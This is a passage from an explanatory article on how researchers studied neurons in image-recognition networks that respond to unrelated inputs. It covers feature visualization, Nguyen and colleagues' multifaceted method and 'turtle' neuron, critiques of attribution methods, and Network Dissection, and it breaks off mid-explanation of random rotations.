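# How researchers first explained neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

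## How researchers find out what a neuron responds to

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a trained neural network that responds strongly to several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common. The best-known example belongs to an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, where, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020), one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers worked on such neurons from about 2013 to 2021. In 2022 the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons, became the standard account. (A feature is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head.)

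Researchers have since returned to reading neurons one at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had adopted these separately trained tools because single neurons seemed too muddled to read. In November 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community.

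### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network passes an input, say the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of neurons, and each neuron turns the numbers it receives from earlier layers into one number of its own, its activation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe the two steps. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. Then it puts the total through a nonlinear function. In the image networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero:

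activation = max(0, w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b)

Here the y's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 0.2 and 1 give a total of −1.1, so the activation is 0.

A large total can have more than one cause. Suppose one neuron in the previous layer responds to whiskers and another to headlights. If both have large positive weights, either can raise the next neuron's activation, and because that activation is a single number, it doesn't show which one did. The arithmetic therefore allows a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one.

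Most layers of these image networks are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations, which researchers call a channel. They usually mean a channel when they refer to "a neuron" in such a network.

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, called a class neuron. Labels determine what each class neuron should respond to. For example, training adjusts the weights until the "Siberian husky" neuron has a high activation for pictures that people labelled as Siberian huskies. The neurons between input and output are called hidden neurons, and they have no labels for what they should respond to.

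Rumelhart and colleagues gave an early demonstration that hidden neurons can learn features nobody specified. They trained a small network on 100 of 104 facts about who was whose aunt, father or wife in two family trees, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people and no information about nationality or age. After training, the network also got the four remaining facts right. One hidden neuron mostly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The researchers learned this only by inspecting the weights, which was manageable because the layer had six neurons.

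### ImageNet and two networks trained on it

Several of the best-studied mixed neurons come from networks trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. The relevant subset was used for a yearly contest and, from 2012 to 2014, had 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with one label per image, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Dog breeds make up 120 of those categories, which is why networks trained on ImageNet have so many neurons for snouts, fur and floppy ears.

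*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) introduced AlexNet, which has eight layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). A variant of AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Seven versions of InceptionV1 combined won the 2014 contest, with an error rate of 6.67% on the same measure.

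### Dataset examples

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network, record the neuron's activation for each one and look at the images that activate it most, called its dataset examples. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described problems with this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The researcher has to choose how many images to keep and then work out what they have in common. It is also hard to tell by eye which part of an image activated the neuron. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on lawns, the neuron may respond to the dog, to the grass or to the way people photograph pets, because the images establish only a correlation.

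The top of the list can also hide a good deal of what the neuron does. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that displays the activations of a near copy of AlexNet while someone holds objects up to a webcam or loads a picture. The nine training images that most activated one channel all showed dog faces. Yet the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, and there were no flowers in the nine. Another channel had nine human faces at the top and responded to a cat and to lions as well. (ImageNet has no category for faces, so this is also a hidden neuron with a role that nobody assigned.)

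Nine images are 0.0007% of a training set of 1.28 million, so they naturally miss some of what a neuron responds to. The neuron's weaker responses still enter the next layer's sums. To cover these too, researchers can sample images from the whole range of activations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe this in *Feature Visualization* as a big advantage of working with real images.

### Feature visualization

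Erhan and colleagues also proposed a method that doesn't use the dataset, called activation maximization, which later became better known as feature visualization. It begins with an image of random noise. A computer calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the neuron's activation, changes every pixel a little in the direction that would increase it, and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed.

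On large image networks the plain version fails. The image fills up with fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron very strongly and look like nothing in the world. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images, and search for

x* = the image x that maximizes activation(x) − penalty(x)

The penalty may be large for extreme pixel values or for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Researchers often get a similar effect by altering the image between steps. Yosinski and colleagues blurred it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps and at each one shifted the image by several pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. These changes suppress patterns that activate the neuron only in one exact position. Strong penalties, especially those learned from real photographs, make the images prettier but also make it harder to know which parts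 come from the neuron and which from the penalty.

The method also shows what causes the neuron to activate. Whatever appears in the finished image got there because it raised the activation, so if whiskers appear, the neuron responds to whiskers themselves.

This method often fails to show the variety of inputs that activate a neuron. Erhan and colleagues started from nine different random images for each neuron and mostly arrived at the same pattern, which they took to mean that a neuron tends to have a single preferred input. That may well have been true of their networks, which were small and trained only on handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural scenes. But in networks trained on ImageNet, a neuron often has several facets, meaning distinct kinds of input that activate it. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) argued that the ordinary procedure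 blends these facets. Different regions of the image develop toward different facets, producing a jumble of fragments in the wrong colours.

A clean image can also mislead. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the standard procedure produces a picture with two eyes and some downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images at once and added a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron responds mostly to the texture of fur. Its dataset examples supported this, as one was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the reward for difference can introduce details, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

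Careful studies therefore use both tools. Olah and colleagues use feature visualization to show what causes a neuron to activate, and dataset examples to check whether a second kind of input also activates it.

### Directions

Researchers can also study several neurons together by looking at a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron. An image that maximizes the sum of their activations is a black and white mosaic. If the first neuron's activation is plotted on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, every input is a point, the sum corresponds to the diagonal direction (1, 1), and the mosaic neuron alone corresponds to (0, 1).

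In a layer of 832 channels, the graph has 832 axes, and each neuron is a direction along one of them. Geometry alone doesn't guarantee that these directions have clearer meanings than other directions. There is some reason to expect them to, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

### Noise, abstraction or compression

Suppose a researcher has found a neuron like the one for dog faces and flowers, and wants to know why it responds to both.

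The mixture may be a mistake. If it is an artefact of the method, a better method should remove it. A single sensible facet should remain once a visualization keeps the facets apart or the researcher looks at many more images. If the mixture is real but is only noise left over from training, the network should classify images about as well after ablation, that is, with the neuron switched off. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the neuron is noise. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, which sets each neuron in two of the layers to zero half of the time so that neurons don't come to depend on particular other neurons. After such training, removing a neuron may barely reduce accuracy even if the neuron is useful.

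Another possibility is that the inputs do share something and the researcher has missed it. Human faces, cat faces and lion faces might seem unrelated until the researcher notices that they are all faces. On this view the neuron represents an abstraction, and one description should cover everything that activates it, even weakly. But people can find a common property in almost any two things. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, both have a symmetrical pair of bright round spots. A proposed description is therefore weak evidence unless it also predicts something new. If the neuron responds to such spots, other objects that have them should activate it, and feature visualization should produce the spots alone, without whiskers or a radiator grille.

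The third explanation is compression, in which unrelated inputs share a neuron because there are too few neurons for each input to have its own. This is plausible because the middle layers of InceptionV1 have between 512 and 832 channels, and the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories. It isn't proof, since many categories can share the same parts and textures. A toy example shows how sharing could work. Two neurons, A and B, have to carry three features. A car activates A, a flower activates B and a cat activates both. Three neurons in the next layer each take a combination of A and B and apply the ReLU.

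| Input | A | B | Car neuron: max(0, A − B) | Flower neuron: max(0, B − A) | Cat neuron: max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and flower together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who inspected A alone would find a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. The next layer has a pure neuron, one that responds to a single concept, for each of cars, cats and flowers. The scheme fails only in the last row, where a car next to a flower produces the same activations as a cat.

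If compression is the right explanation, the inputs that activate the same neuron should be unrelated and rarely occur together, and later layers should be able to separate them. Rare co-occurrence is weak evidence on ImageNet, because the typical photograph has one central object and most pairs of categories rarely appear together. Separation isn't enough either, because later layers can also distinguish a human from a lion after an earlier neuron has responded to both as faces. A convincing case for compression also has to show that no single description fits all the inputs.

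## The grocery store neuron and the turtle neuron (2016)

By 2015 researchers knew of neurons with several facets, but nobody had a systematic way to make a separate picture of each facet. Yosinski and colleagues had used their webcam program to find one such neuron, which detected human, cat and lion faces. It was channel 151 of the 256 in the fifth layer of their network, and it kept responding despite changes in the face's size or pose or in the lighting. Because all of these inputs are faces, the neuron gives no reason to suspect noise or compression. They found other channels in the fourth and fifth layers that each matched one natural thing, such as text, fruit or shoulders. Some channels matched nothing natural, and the researchers thought the network might divide up the world differently from people.

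Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, studied this kind of variety in class neurons. The network correctly labels photographs of oranges and pool tables even though each come in very different styles. To draw the styles separately, Wei and colleagues altered the path between the class neuron and the pixels. Feature visualization calculates how each pixel affects the class neuron, and that effect has to pass through two large layers of hidden neurons. A hidden neuron outputs zero and blocks the effect if its total input is negative, so the picture depends on which hidden neurons are on. In one test they turned off a random half of them, as dropout does in training. Turning off different halves produced different poses, species, layouts or sizes for the same class, while changing the random starting image had less effect.

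A class neuron's facets therefore seem to depend on which group of hidden neurons activates it. But Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that this method had shown only two facets per class neuron. It also gave no systematic way to find the others. In 2016 they published an alternative called multifaceted feature visualization, which they also tried on hidden neurons.

### The algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that ordinary feature visualization blends facets because nothing specifies which facet to draw. To specify one, they started the optimization from a blurry average of real photographs that all show that facet, instead of from random noise.

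They worked with CaffeNet, a slight variant of AlexNet with almost the same accuracy. Its first five layers are convolutional. The last three, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, which means each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before it and so from the whole picture. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 hidden neurons each, and fc8 has 1,000 class neurons.

For a class neuron such as "bell pepper", the algorithm has six steps:

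1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images with that label through the network, and record the 4,096 activations in fc7 for each one. These numbers are the image's code.
2. Shorten each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
3. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that lays out the images on a flat map so that those with similar codes end up close together.
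4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means. This method places ten centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its images and repeats.
5. In each cluster, take the 15 images nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run feature visualization from that average, with the usual measures against unnatural images.

This gives ten pictures, one per cluster. The number 15 was chosen by trial and error and worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200. In the last step, the main way of reducing noise was a penalty on total variation, which smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels while preserving sharp edges.

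The averages also gave the pictures much more natural colours. Wei and colleagues had made six versions of one photograph with wildly different colour schemes and found that the activations at the end of the convolutional layers differed by less than 1%. If the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for a green sky as for a blue one, optimization from noise does little to make the sky blue, whereas an average of real photographs provides a blue sky from the start.

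The optimization might merely sharpen the photographs that went into the average. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues took two photographs from different clusters, such as ostrich heads against a blue sky and ostriches on a distant plain, made eight blends between them, and started the optimization from each blend. The finished picture usually showed one facet or the other, not a mixture. It kept the colours and general theme of a photograph but changed details such as the number of ostriches. When they started from an average of 15 images, the finished picture often didn't follow the average's most visible outlines and showed the object at a different size.

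The network contributes much of the detail, but the layout and colours come partly from the photographs. A clean picture made this way is therefore somewhat weaker evidence about a neuron than one generated from noise. For example, if the average of the photographs has a blue background and the result is an underwater scene, the water may come from that background rather than from the neuron.

The same paper introduced a fix for another common fault, in which several heads or fragments of lighthouse crowd into one image. The optimization first makes a blurry picture with one object in the middle, then works on the centre more than the edges. The fix helped when the optimization started from noise, but added little when it started from an average image, because those images usually had a central object already.

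### The grocery store and the bell pepper

The method worked well on class neurons. For "grocery store", Nguyen and colleagues obtained separate pictures of produce in rows, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The ten clusters for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. Other class neurons had facets at least as varied:

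| Class neuron | Some of its facets |
|---|---|
| Movie theater | Rows of seats facing a stage; the building from outside, by day and by night |
| Convertible | Cars of different colours, from the front and from the rear |
| Pool table | Balls close up on green felt; a whole table on a white background; tables in dark rooms |
| Bow tie | The tie alone; one person wearing one; two people; cats wearing bow ties |
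| Fishing reel | A reel close up; a reel beside a fish on grass; people fishing at sea |

These neurons are multifaceted but not polysemantic. A shop front and a row of artichokes look nothing alike, but both belong to the concept of a grocery store. One neuron responds to both because people gave both kinds of photograph the same label, and training adjusted the weights to fit that label.

Nguyen and colleagues made pictures to activate the "grocery store" neuron, but the network's top label for one was "custard apple" and for another "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. This happened partly because many training images labelled "grocery store" show only rows of apples or artichokes, and could just as well have been labelled as the fruit or vegetable. ImageNet allows one label per image, so a facet of one class can be the main subject of another. The penalties for unnatural images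 also contributed, since without them the optimization could easily have pushed "grocery store" to the top.

The optimization didn't produce stuffed peppers, even though one of the ten bell pepper clusters contained them. In a separate test, it turned photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the neuron may ignore the stuffing. Another possibility is that whole peppers are so common in the training data that the optimization drifts toward them from almost any starting point. In that case, the pictures for a hidden neuron could also lack a facet that the neuron responds to.

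### Facets from layer to layer

A hidden neuron has no label, so there is no ready-made set of images to cluster. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the 1,000 images that most activated the neuron, out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training images. For a convolutional neuron, they used patches of these images the same size as the area the neuron receives input from. They also replaced the fc7 code with the activations of the neuron's own layer. Using only 25 to 150 images gave no visible improvement.

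Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer onward, neurons had different facets, which at first varied only in rotation, pose or colour. In higher layers, the facets also varied in the number of objects and eventually in the type of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a view of two ostriches far away. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this trend to invariance, meaning that higher neurons keep responding through larger changes in the image. Some of the trend also follows from size, because a first-layer neuron in AlexNet receives a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small to show a scene with several objects.

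The example neurons were hand-picked to show variety, and the layers were compared by eye, with no measure of how different two facets are. The direction of the trend is still plausible, because Yosinski and colleagues had already seen a large jump in the variety of pictures between the fifth layer and the sixth, where the fully connected layers begin.

The facets stopped making sense in fc6 and fc7, where a single picture of what a neuron responds to often seemed to combine very different objects. Nguyen and colleagues believed nobody had reported this before.

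### The turtle neuron

The picture produced for neuron 22 in fc6 looked like a turtle crossed with a scuba diver. The 15 validation images that activated the neuron most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it detects "something underwater."

The rest of the top 1,000 images didn't fit. The clusters included turtles, divers and sharks, but also bells, human faces and trucks. The researchers then started the optimization from the average image of each cluster, as they had for the class neurons. Every starting image led to much the same picture, a turtle that seemed to be wearing goggles, even when the cluster showed faces or trucks.

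Other hidden neurons behaved similarly. Neuron 461 in fc6 responded to photocopiers, trucks and dogs, but the optimization turned all of them into a yellow dog. Two neurons in fc7 kept producing an arch and a bird with brownish feathers. The method mostly failed to separate facets for the hidden neurons in fc6 and fc7, but it could do so for class neurons in the same network. With the same validation images and number of clusters, the "restaurant" class neuron gave distinct pictures of dining rooms and plates of food.

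The mixture of images should be interpreted with caution, because 1,000 images is a long list. The validation set has only 50 images of each class, so at least 950 of the top 1,000 images for the "ostrich" neuron must have other labels. Nguyen and colleagues found leopards and lizards among them, and the optimization didn't always reproduce the animals it started from. The leopards are on the list because there are too few ostriches to fill it and leopards are among the images that activate the neuron most strongly after ostriches, not because the neuron represents both animals. The trucks on the turtle neuron's list might likewise cause only weak responses in a neuron that mainly responds to turtles. But the length of the list can't explain everything. Class neurons are trained with labels, yet even among their very strongest images, often 1 in 9 came from another class.

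### Four explanations

Nguyen and colleagues considered several reasons why the turtle neuron might produce such a picture.

The mixing could be a fault of the clustering. If ten clusters are too few to separate turtles, divers, whales and sharks, the averages would already be mixtures, and so would the images optimized from them. More clusters, or a different optimization objective, might produce clean facets. This would explain the turtle crossed with a diver, but it doesn't explain well why the optimization produced a turtle in the face and truck cases, where the starting image contained none.

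A second possibility is that the neuron represents an abstract concept, such as "something underwater." This would cover turtles, divers, whales and sharks, and would help tell many classes apart. But the neuron also responds to trucks, bells, faces and turtles photographed against a black background, which don't fit the concept. If the neuron represents an abstraction, it must be a less obvious one.

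The neuron might also be a true amalgam that detects several unrelated things. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that training could produce such a neuron because the network uses fc6 neurons to classify many types of images, and only the last layer has to keep the classes apart. Neuron 22 could therefore provide evidence to both a turtle class neuron and a truck class neuron, while other neurons distinguish turtles from trucks.

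Finally, the neuron could be part of a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In that case neuron 22 may have no meaning of its own that a person could name. It would then be a mistake to ask what the neuron represents by itself, and the picture of a turtle with goggles would be misleading. In a figure caption, Nguyen and colleagues called a distributed code of abstract concepts the likely reason for the blended pictures, but in their supplement they presented it more cautiously, as one hypothesis among others.

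They also called it "mutually exclusive" with the amalgam there, which is hard to follow. A neuron that takes part in many concepts will look like an amalgam to anyone who studies it alone. The more useful difference is in what each explanation predicts about the other neurons. If turtles have a distributed code, then many neurons besides neuron 22 should respond to turtles, each with its own assortment of other things, and the combination should identify a turtle. Pictures of one neuron can't test that. (Experiments that compared single neurons with combinations of them had begun in 2013.)

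None of the four is quite the compression hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that neurons are shared because many classes can use them, but didn't say that the network is short of neurons. Layer fc6 has 4,096 neurons and there are 1,000 classes, so each class could in principle have had four neurons of its own. The network would be short of neurons only if it needed far more features than classes, which is possible, but nobody had measured that here.

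The optimization might arrive at the same picture from every start simply because a neuron adds up its inputs. If a turtle shell contributes 2 to the total and a pair of goggles contributes 3, an image with both scores 5, so the optimization favors adding goggles to a turtle and a turtle to goggles. This would happen whether the neuron was an amalgam or an "underwater" neuron. The strange picture therefore shows that shells and goggles both raise the activation, but it gives little evidence of why they share a neuron.

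### The goggles

Nguyen and colleagues saw that the clusters left out the possibility that the neuron responded to some detail the photographs had in common, rather than to turtles or trucks as such. To find out which parts of the images mattered, they used two methods that trace a neuron's activation back to the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced Deconv, short for deconvolution, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It runs an image through the network, keeps the activation of one neuron and sets the rest of that layer to zero. It then sends this activation back down through a reversed copy of the network. Some layers of the original network keep only the strongest activation in each small area, so Deconv uses a record of where these were to put the signal back in the right place. The result resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts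 that contributed most to the neuron's activation stand out.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also works backward. It treats the neuron's activation as an amount of relevance and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of each pixel's relevance.

Deconv produced mostly noise, but the LRP heatmaps were clearer. They showed the turtle neuron responding to divers, sharks and turtles, and also highlighted a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. In the four synthetic pictures, the most important feature was a pair of circles that looked like goggles.

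Diving masks, wheels, bells and heads are all roughly round, so the neuron may detect some kind of round shape with a rim. It would then be a fairly ordinary shape detector whose best examples happen to be underwater, rather than an amalgam or an "underwater" neuron. This may well be part of the explanation, though whales and sharks don't obviously have such circles. Nguyen and colleagues instead concluded that the neuron might be an amalgam and that its main facet was a "turtle with goggles", and in the main paper they wrote that the two methods had not settled the question.

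The researchers could have tested whether the neuron detects round shapes. If it does, plain rings should activate it, as should a wheel without a truck. Painting over the circles in a photograph of a diver should reduce the activation sharply, and painting over the water should do little. The heatmaps are weaker evidence because they depend on rules for dividing up relevance that may not match how the activation would change if the image were altered.

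Later work raised more doubts about both tools. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) showed, through mathematical analysis and experiments, that Deconv essentially recovers part of the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods of this family and found that the explanations from seven, including Deconv and LRP, didn't depend on the weights of later layers. An explanation of a neuron has to depend on that neuron's weights. If LRP highlights the circles in an image because the early layers respond strongly to circles, it might highlight them for many fc6 neurons, and the highlighted goggles would be weak evidence about neuron 22 in particular. Comparing heatmaps of the same image for several fc6 neurons would show whether that happened.

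### How common such neurons are

The turtle neuron is one of a handful of examples. Gale, Martin and colleagues, including Nguyen, studied AlexNet much more systematically in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). For each neuron, they generated 100 images with a newer version of feature visualization, displayed them together and asked five or six paid volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The study covered half of the neurons in fc6, all 256 channels in the fifth layer and nearly all the class neurons.

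At least 80% of the judges saw a common object in the images for 59.3% of the class neurons, but for only 3.1% of the neurons in fc6 and 4.3% of the channels in the fifth layer. When people agreed that a class neuron's images showed an object, they named the right category about 95% of the time. So the images can convey what a neuron detects, and the turtle neuron was not unusual in being hard to name.

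The 3.1% figure excludes any pure neurons that respond only to a colour, shape or texture, because volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared nothing else. A neuron that responded only to round shapes would have counted among the other 96.9%. The result shows that fc6 is not full of neurons for single objects, but it leaves open how many of the rest have a single simple meaning.

Gale and colleagues also found that a neuron's strongest images can make it look more selective than it is. For one fc6 neuron, 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies, which would lead most people to call it a butterfly detector. But 72 of the set's 1,241 monarch photographs didn't activate it at all, and other butterfly photographs produced activations everywhere between zero and the maximum. Gale and colleagues thought the neuron was responding to an unknown feature more common in monarchs than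 in other things. The turtle neuron could also be responding to such a feature, but one less closely tied to a single animal.

### Judgements of the method

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and k-means set to ten will return ten clusters whether a neuron has one facet or fifty. The ten pictures of bell peppers therefore don't show that the neuron has ten facets. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and left the problem of finding the true number unsolved. They also noted that the largest cluster might be large only because k-means had failed to divide it.

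A deeper problem for hidden neurons is that the clusters depend on the activations of the whole layer. Trucks and faces produce different activations across the 4,096 neurons of fc6, so they land in different clusters even if neuron 22 responds to exactly the same circle in both. The algorithm groups images by their overall content, which may not be what made this one neuron respond. This hardly matters for a class neuron, because it normally responds to the object in the photograph.

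Later in 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, described the earlier pictures of hidden neurons in fully connected layers as "alien and difficult to interpret". Their new method adds a second network, which co-authors Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained to generate realistic images from a code of 4,096 numbers. The optimization adjusts this code instead of the pixels, so it can produce only images that the second network can generate. The new pictures were far more realistic, although faces came out badly, and they often showed the same feature for a hidden neuron as the older pictures did.

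The generator didn't solve the problem of facets. When very diverse images activated a neuron, the generator's pictures tended to lack a clear overall structure, and Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues called for more research on methods that draw each type of image separately. One of their examples was a neuron that responded to television screens and also to people on television. Unlike turtles and trucks, these occur together, so it makes sense for a network to combine them.

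In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that the 2016 algorithm "had limited success" and that the generator worked very well but could be tricky. They preferred the simpler method of rewarding differences between images, but said that methods that begin with real images, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, split facets more naturally.

The inventors, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, came to much the same view in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). They reviewed five ways of getting diverse pictures, including their own, and judged that all had limited success and added settings that someone has to choose. They also suggested studying groups of neurons, because concepts in modern networks can be highly distributed. Their verdict is fair for fc6 and fc7 but seems a little harsh for class neurons, since the grocery store and bell pepper pictures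 worked as intended.

### Separating facets by their causes

Researchers still start from real images when they want clearer pictures. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activations it produces in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from a set of real reference images, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. For a hidden neuron, the references are the image patches that activate it most. LRP scores reduce the influence of irrelevant features, such as the grass behind a bird when the neuron responds to beaks.

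Görgün and colleagues tested their pictures for the class neurons of a network called ResNet50 with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. CLIP's first choice was the right category for 66.6% of them, compared with 6.7% for pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization* and 69.1% for real photographs. This is a large improvement in how recognizable the pictures are, but if a neuron's references include both turtles and trucks, someone still has to decide whether they belong together.

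Two other recent methods change the network so that each facet has its own neuron. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) identifies mixed channels and splits each one into several channels that each respond to one concept. Ordinary feature visualization can then draw each new channel separately, without a special starting image.

*DUNE* (2026) uses a sorting method directly relevant to the turtle neuron. For each input that strongly activates a neuron, it calculates how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed. It then splits the original neuron into subunits, each connected to a different group of those earlier neurons. For example, if a neuron receives input from a whisker detector with a weight of 2 and a headlight detector with a weight of 3, one subunit would take the whisker connection and the other the headlight connection. The subunits'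 combined activation exactly equals the original neuron's, so the network's predictions don't change.

With this method, photographs of trucks and turtles count as different facets only if they activate the neuron through different earlier neurons. Neuron 22 would be an amalgam, in Nguyen and colleagues' sense, if wheels, bells and diving masks reached it by separate routes. If they all reached it through the same detectors for round shapes, they would form a single facet, and the image of a turtle with goggles would reflect only the neuron's response to round shapes.

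## Tests of whether a single neuron is worth reading (2013 to 2018)

The fc6 neuron that responds to both turtles and trucks is puzzling only if single neurons are normally meaningful. If any combination of neurons responds to a similar mixture, this one needs no special explanation. Researchers began testing whether that is the case in 2013, three years before Nguyen and colleagues produced the turtle image. In 2018, others tested whether such neurons are noise the network could do without, which would be a different reason to dismiss them.

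### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions. They found a neuron's dataset examples among images not used in training. Then they gave every neuron in the layer a random weight and ranked the same images by the weighted sum of the activations. If φ(x) stands for the list of activations that image x produces in the layer, the two rankings use these scores:

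neuron i: φ(x) · eᵢ

random direction: φ(x) · v

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, and v is a list of random weights. The dot means multiplying the lists on either side of it entry by entry and adding up the results.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in AlexNet and in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and judged the results by eye. In the digit network, they described one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke. They described one random direction about as clearly, as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round stroke. The top images for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, which is all the combinations of values a layer can take, and that single neurons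 are not special in this respect.

This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Szegedy and colleagues showed a few rows of images and didn't report how many neurons or directions looked meaningful. The top images in almost any such list are also likely to look alike, because a trained network produces similar activations for similar images. If one slanted 5 has a very large weighted sum, other slanted 5s will have large sums too, whatever the weights are. The test may therefore mostly show that the layer groups similar images. The researchers acknowledged that this kind of analysis covers only part of the possible inputs and doesn't explain what happens on the rest.

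The result is also weaker evidence against reading single neurons than it may seem. The random directions looked as coherent as the neurons, but this doesn't mean that the neurons looked incoherent. The result also doesn't explain why one neuron responds only to dog heads while another responds to both turtles and trucks.

### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images that people or software had labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records, for example, which pixels of a photograph belong to a lamp.

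For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. The places where the neuron exceeds this level are its active region. They enlarged this region to the size of the image and measured how well it overlaps with each labelled concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both the active region and the concept ÷ pixels in either one

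Both counts are totals over many images. Suppose a neuron's active region covers 100 pixels, people labelled 400 pixels as "cat", and all 100 active pixels lie on cats. The IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04. A cut-off this low is reasonable because the active region is small by design, so even a perfectly chosen region can cover only a fraction of a common concept.

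Now suppose the neuron mixes two concepts, with 50 of its active pixels on cats and 50 on cars, and that cars also have 400 labelled pixels. The score for each concept is 50/(100 + 400 − 50), or 0.11, well above the cut-off. Because Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label for each neuron, they would count this one as a cat detector or a car detector, with no sign that it was mixed. If the active pixels were spread evenly over ten such concepts, each would score 10/490, or 0.02, and the neuron would not count as a detector of anything.

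Network Dissection tested its automatic labels by showing paid raters 15 images per neuron, with the patches that activated the neuron highlighted. Among the fifth-layer neurons that people could interpret, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the Broden dataset has few labels for such simple patterns.

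To test the claim about random directions, Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and applied a random rotation to them. This replaces the 256 neurons with 256 new directions, each a weighted combination of all the old ones. A case with two neurons shows the idea. If A responds only to cats and B only to cars, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the new axes

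(A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2

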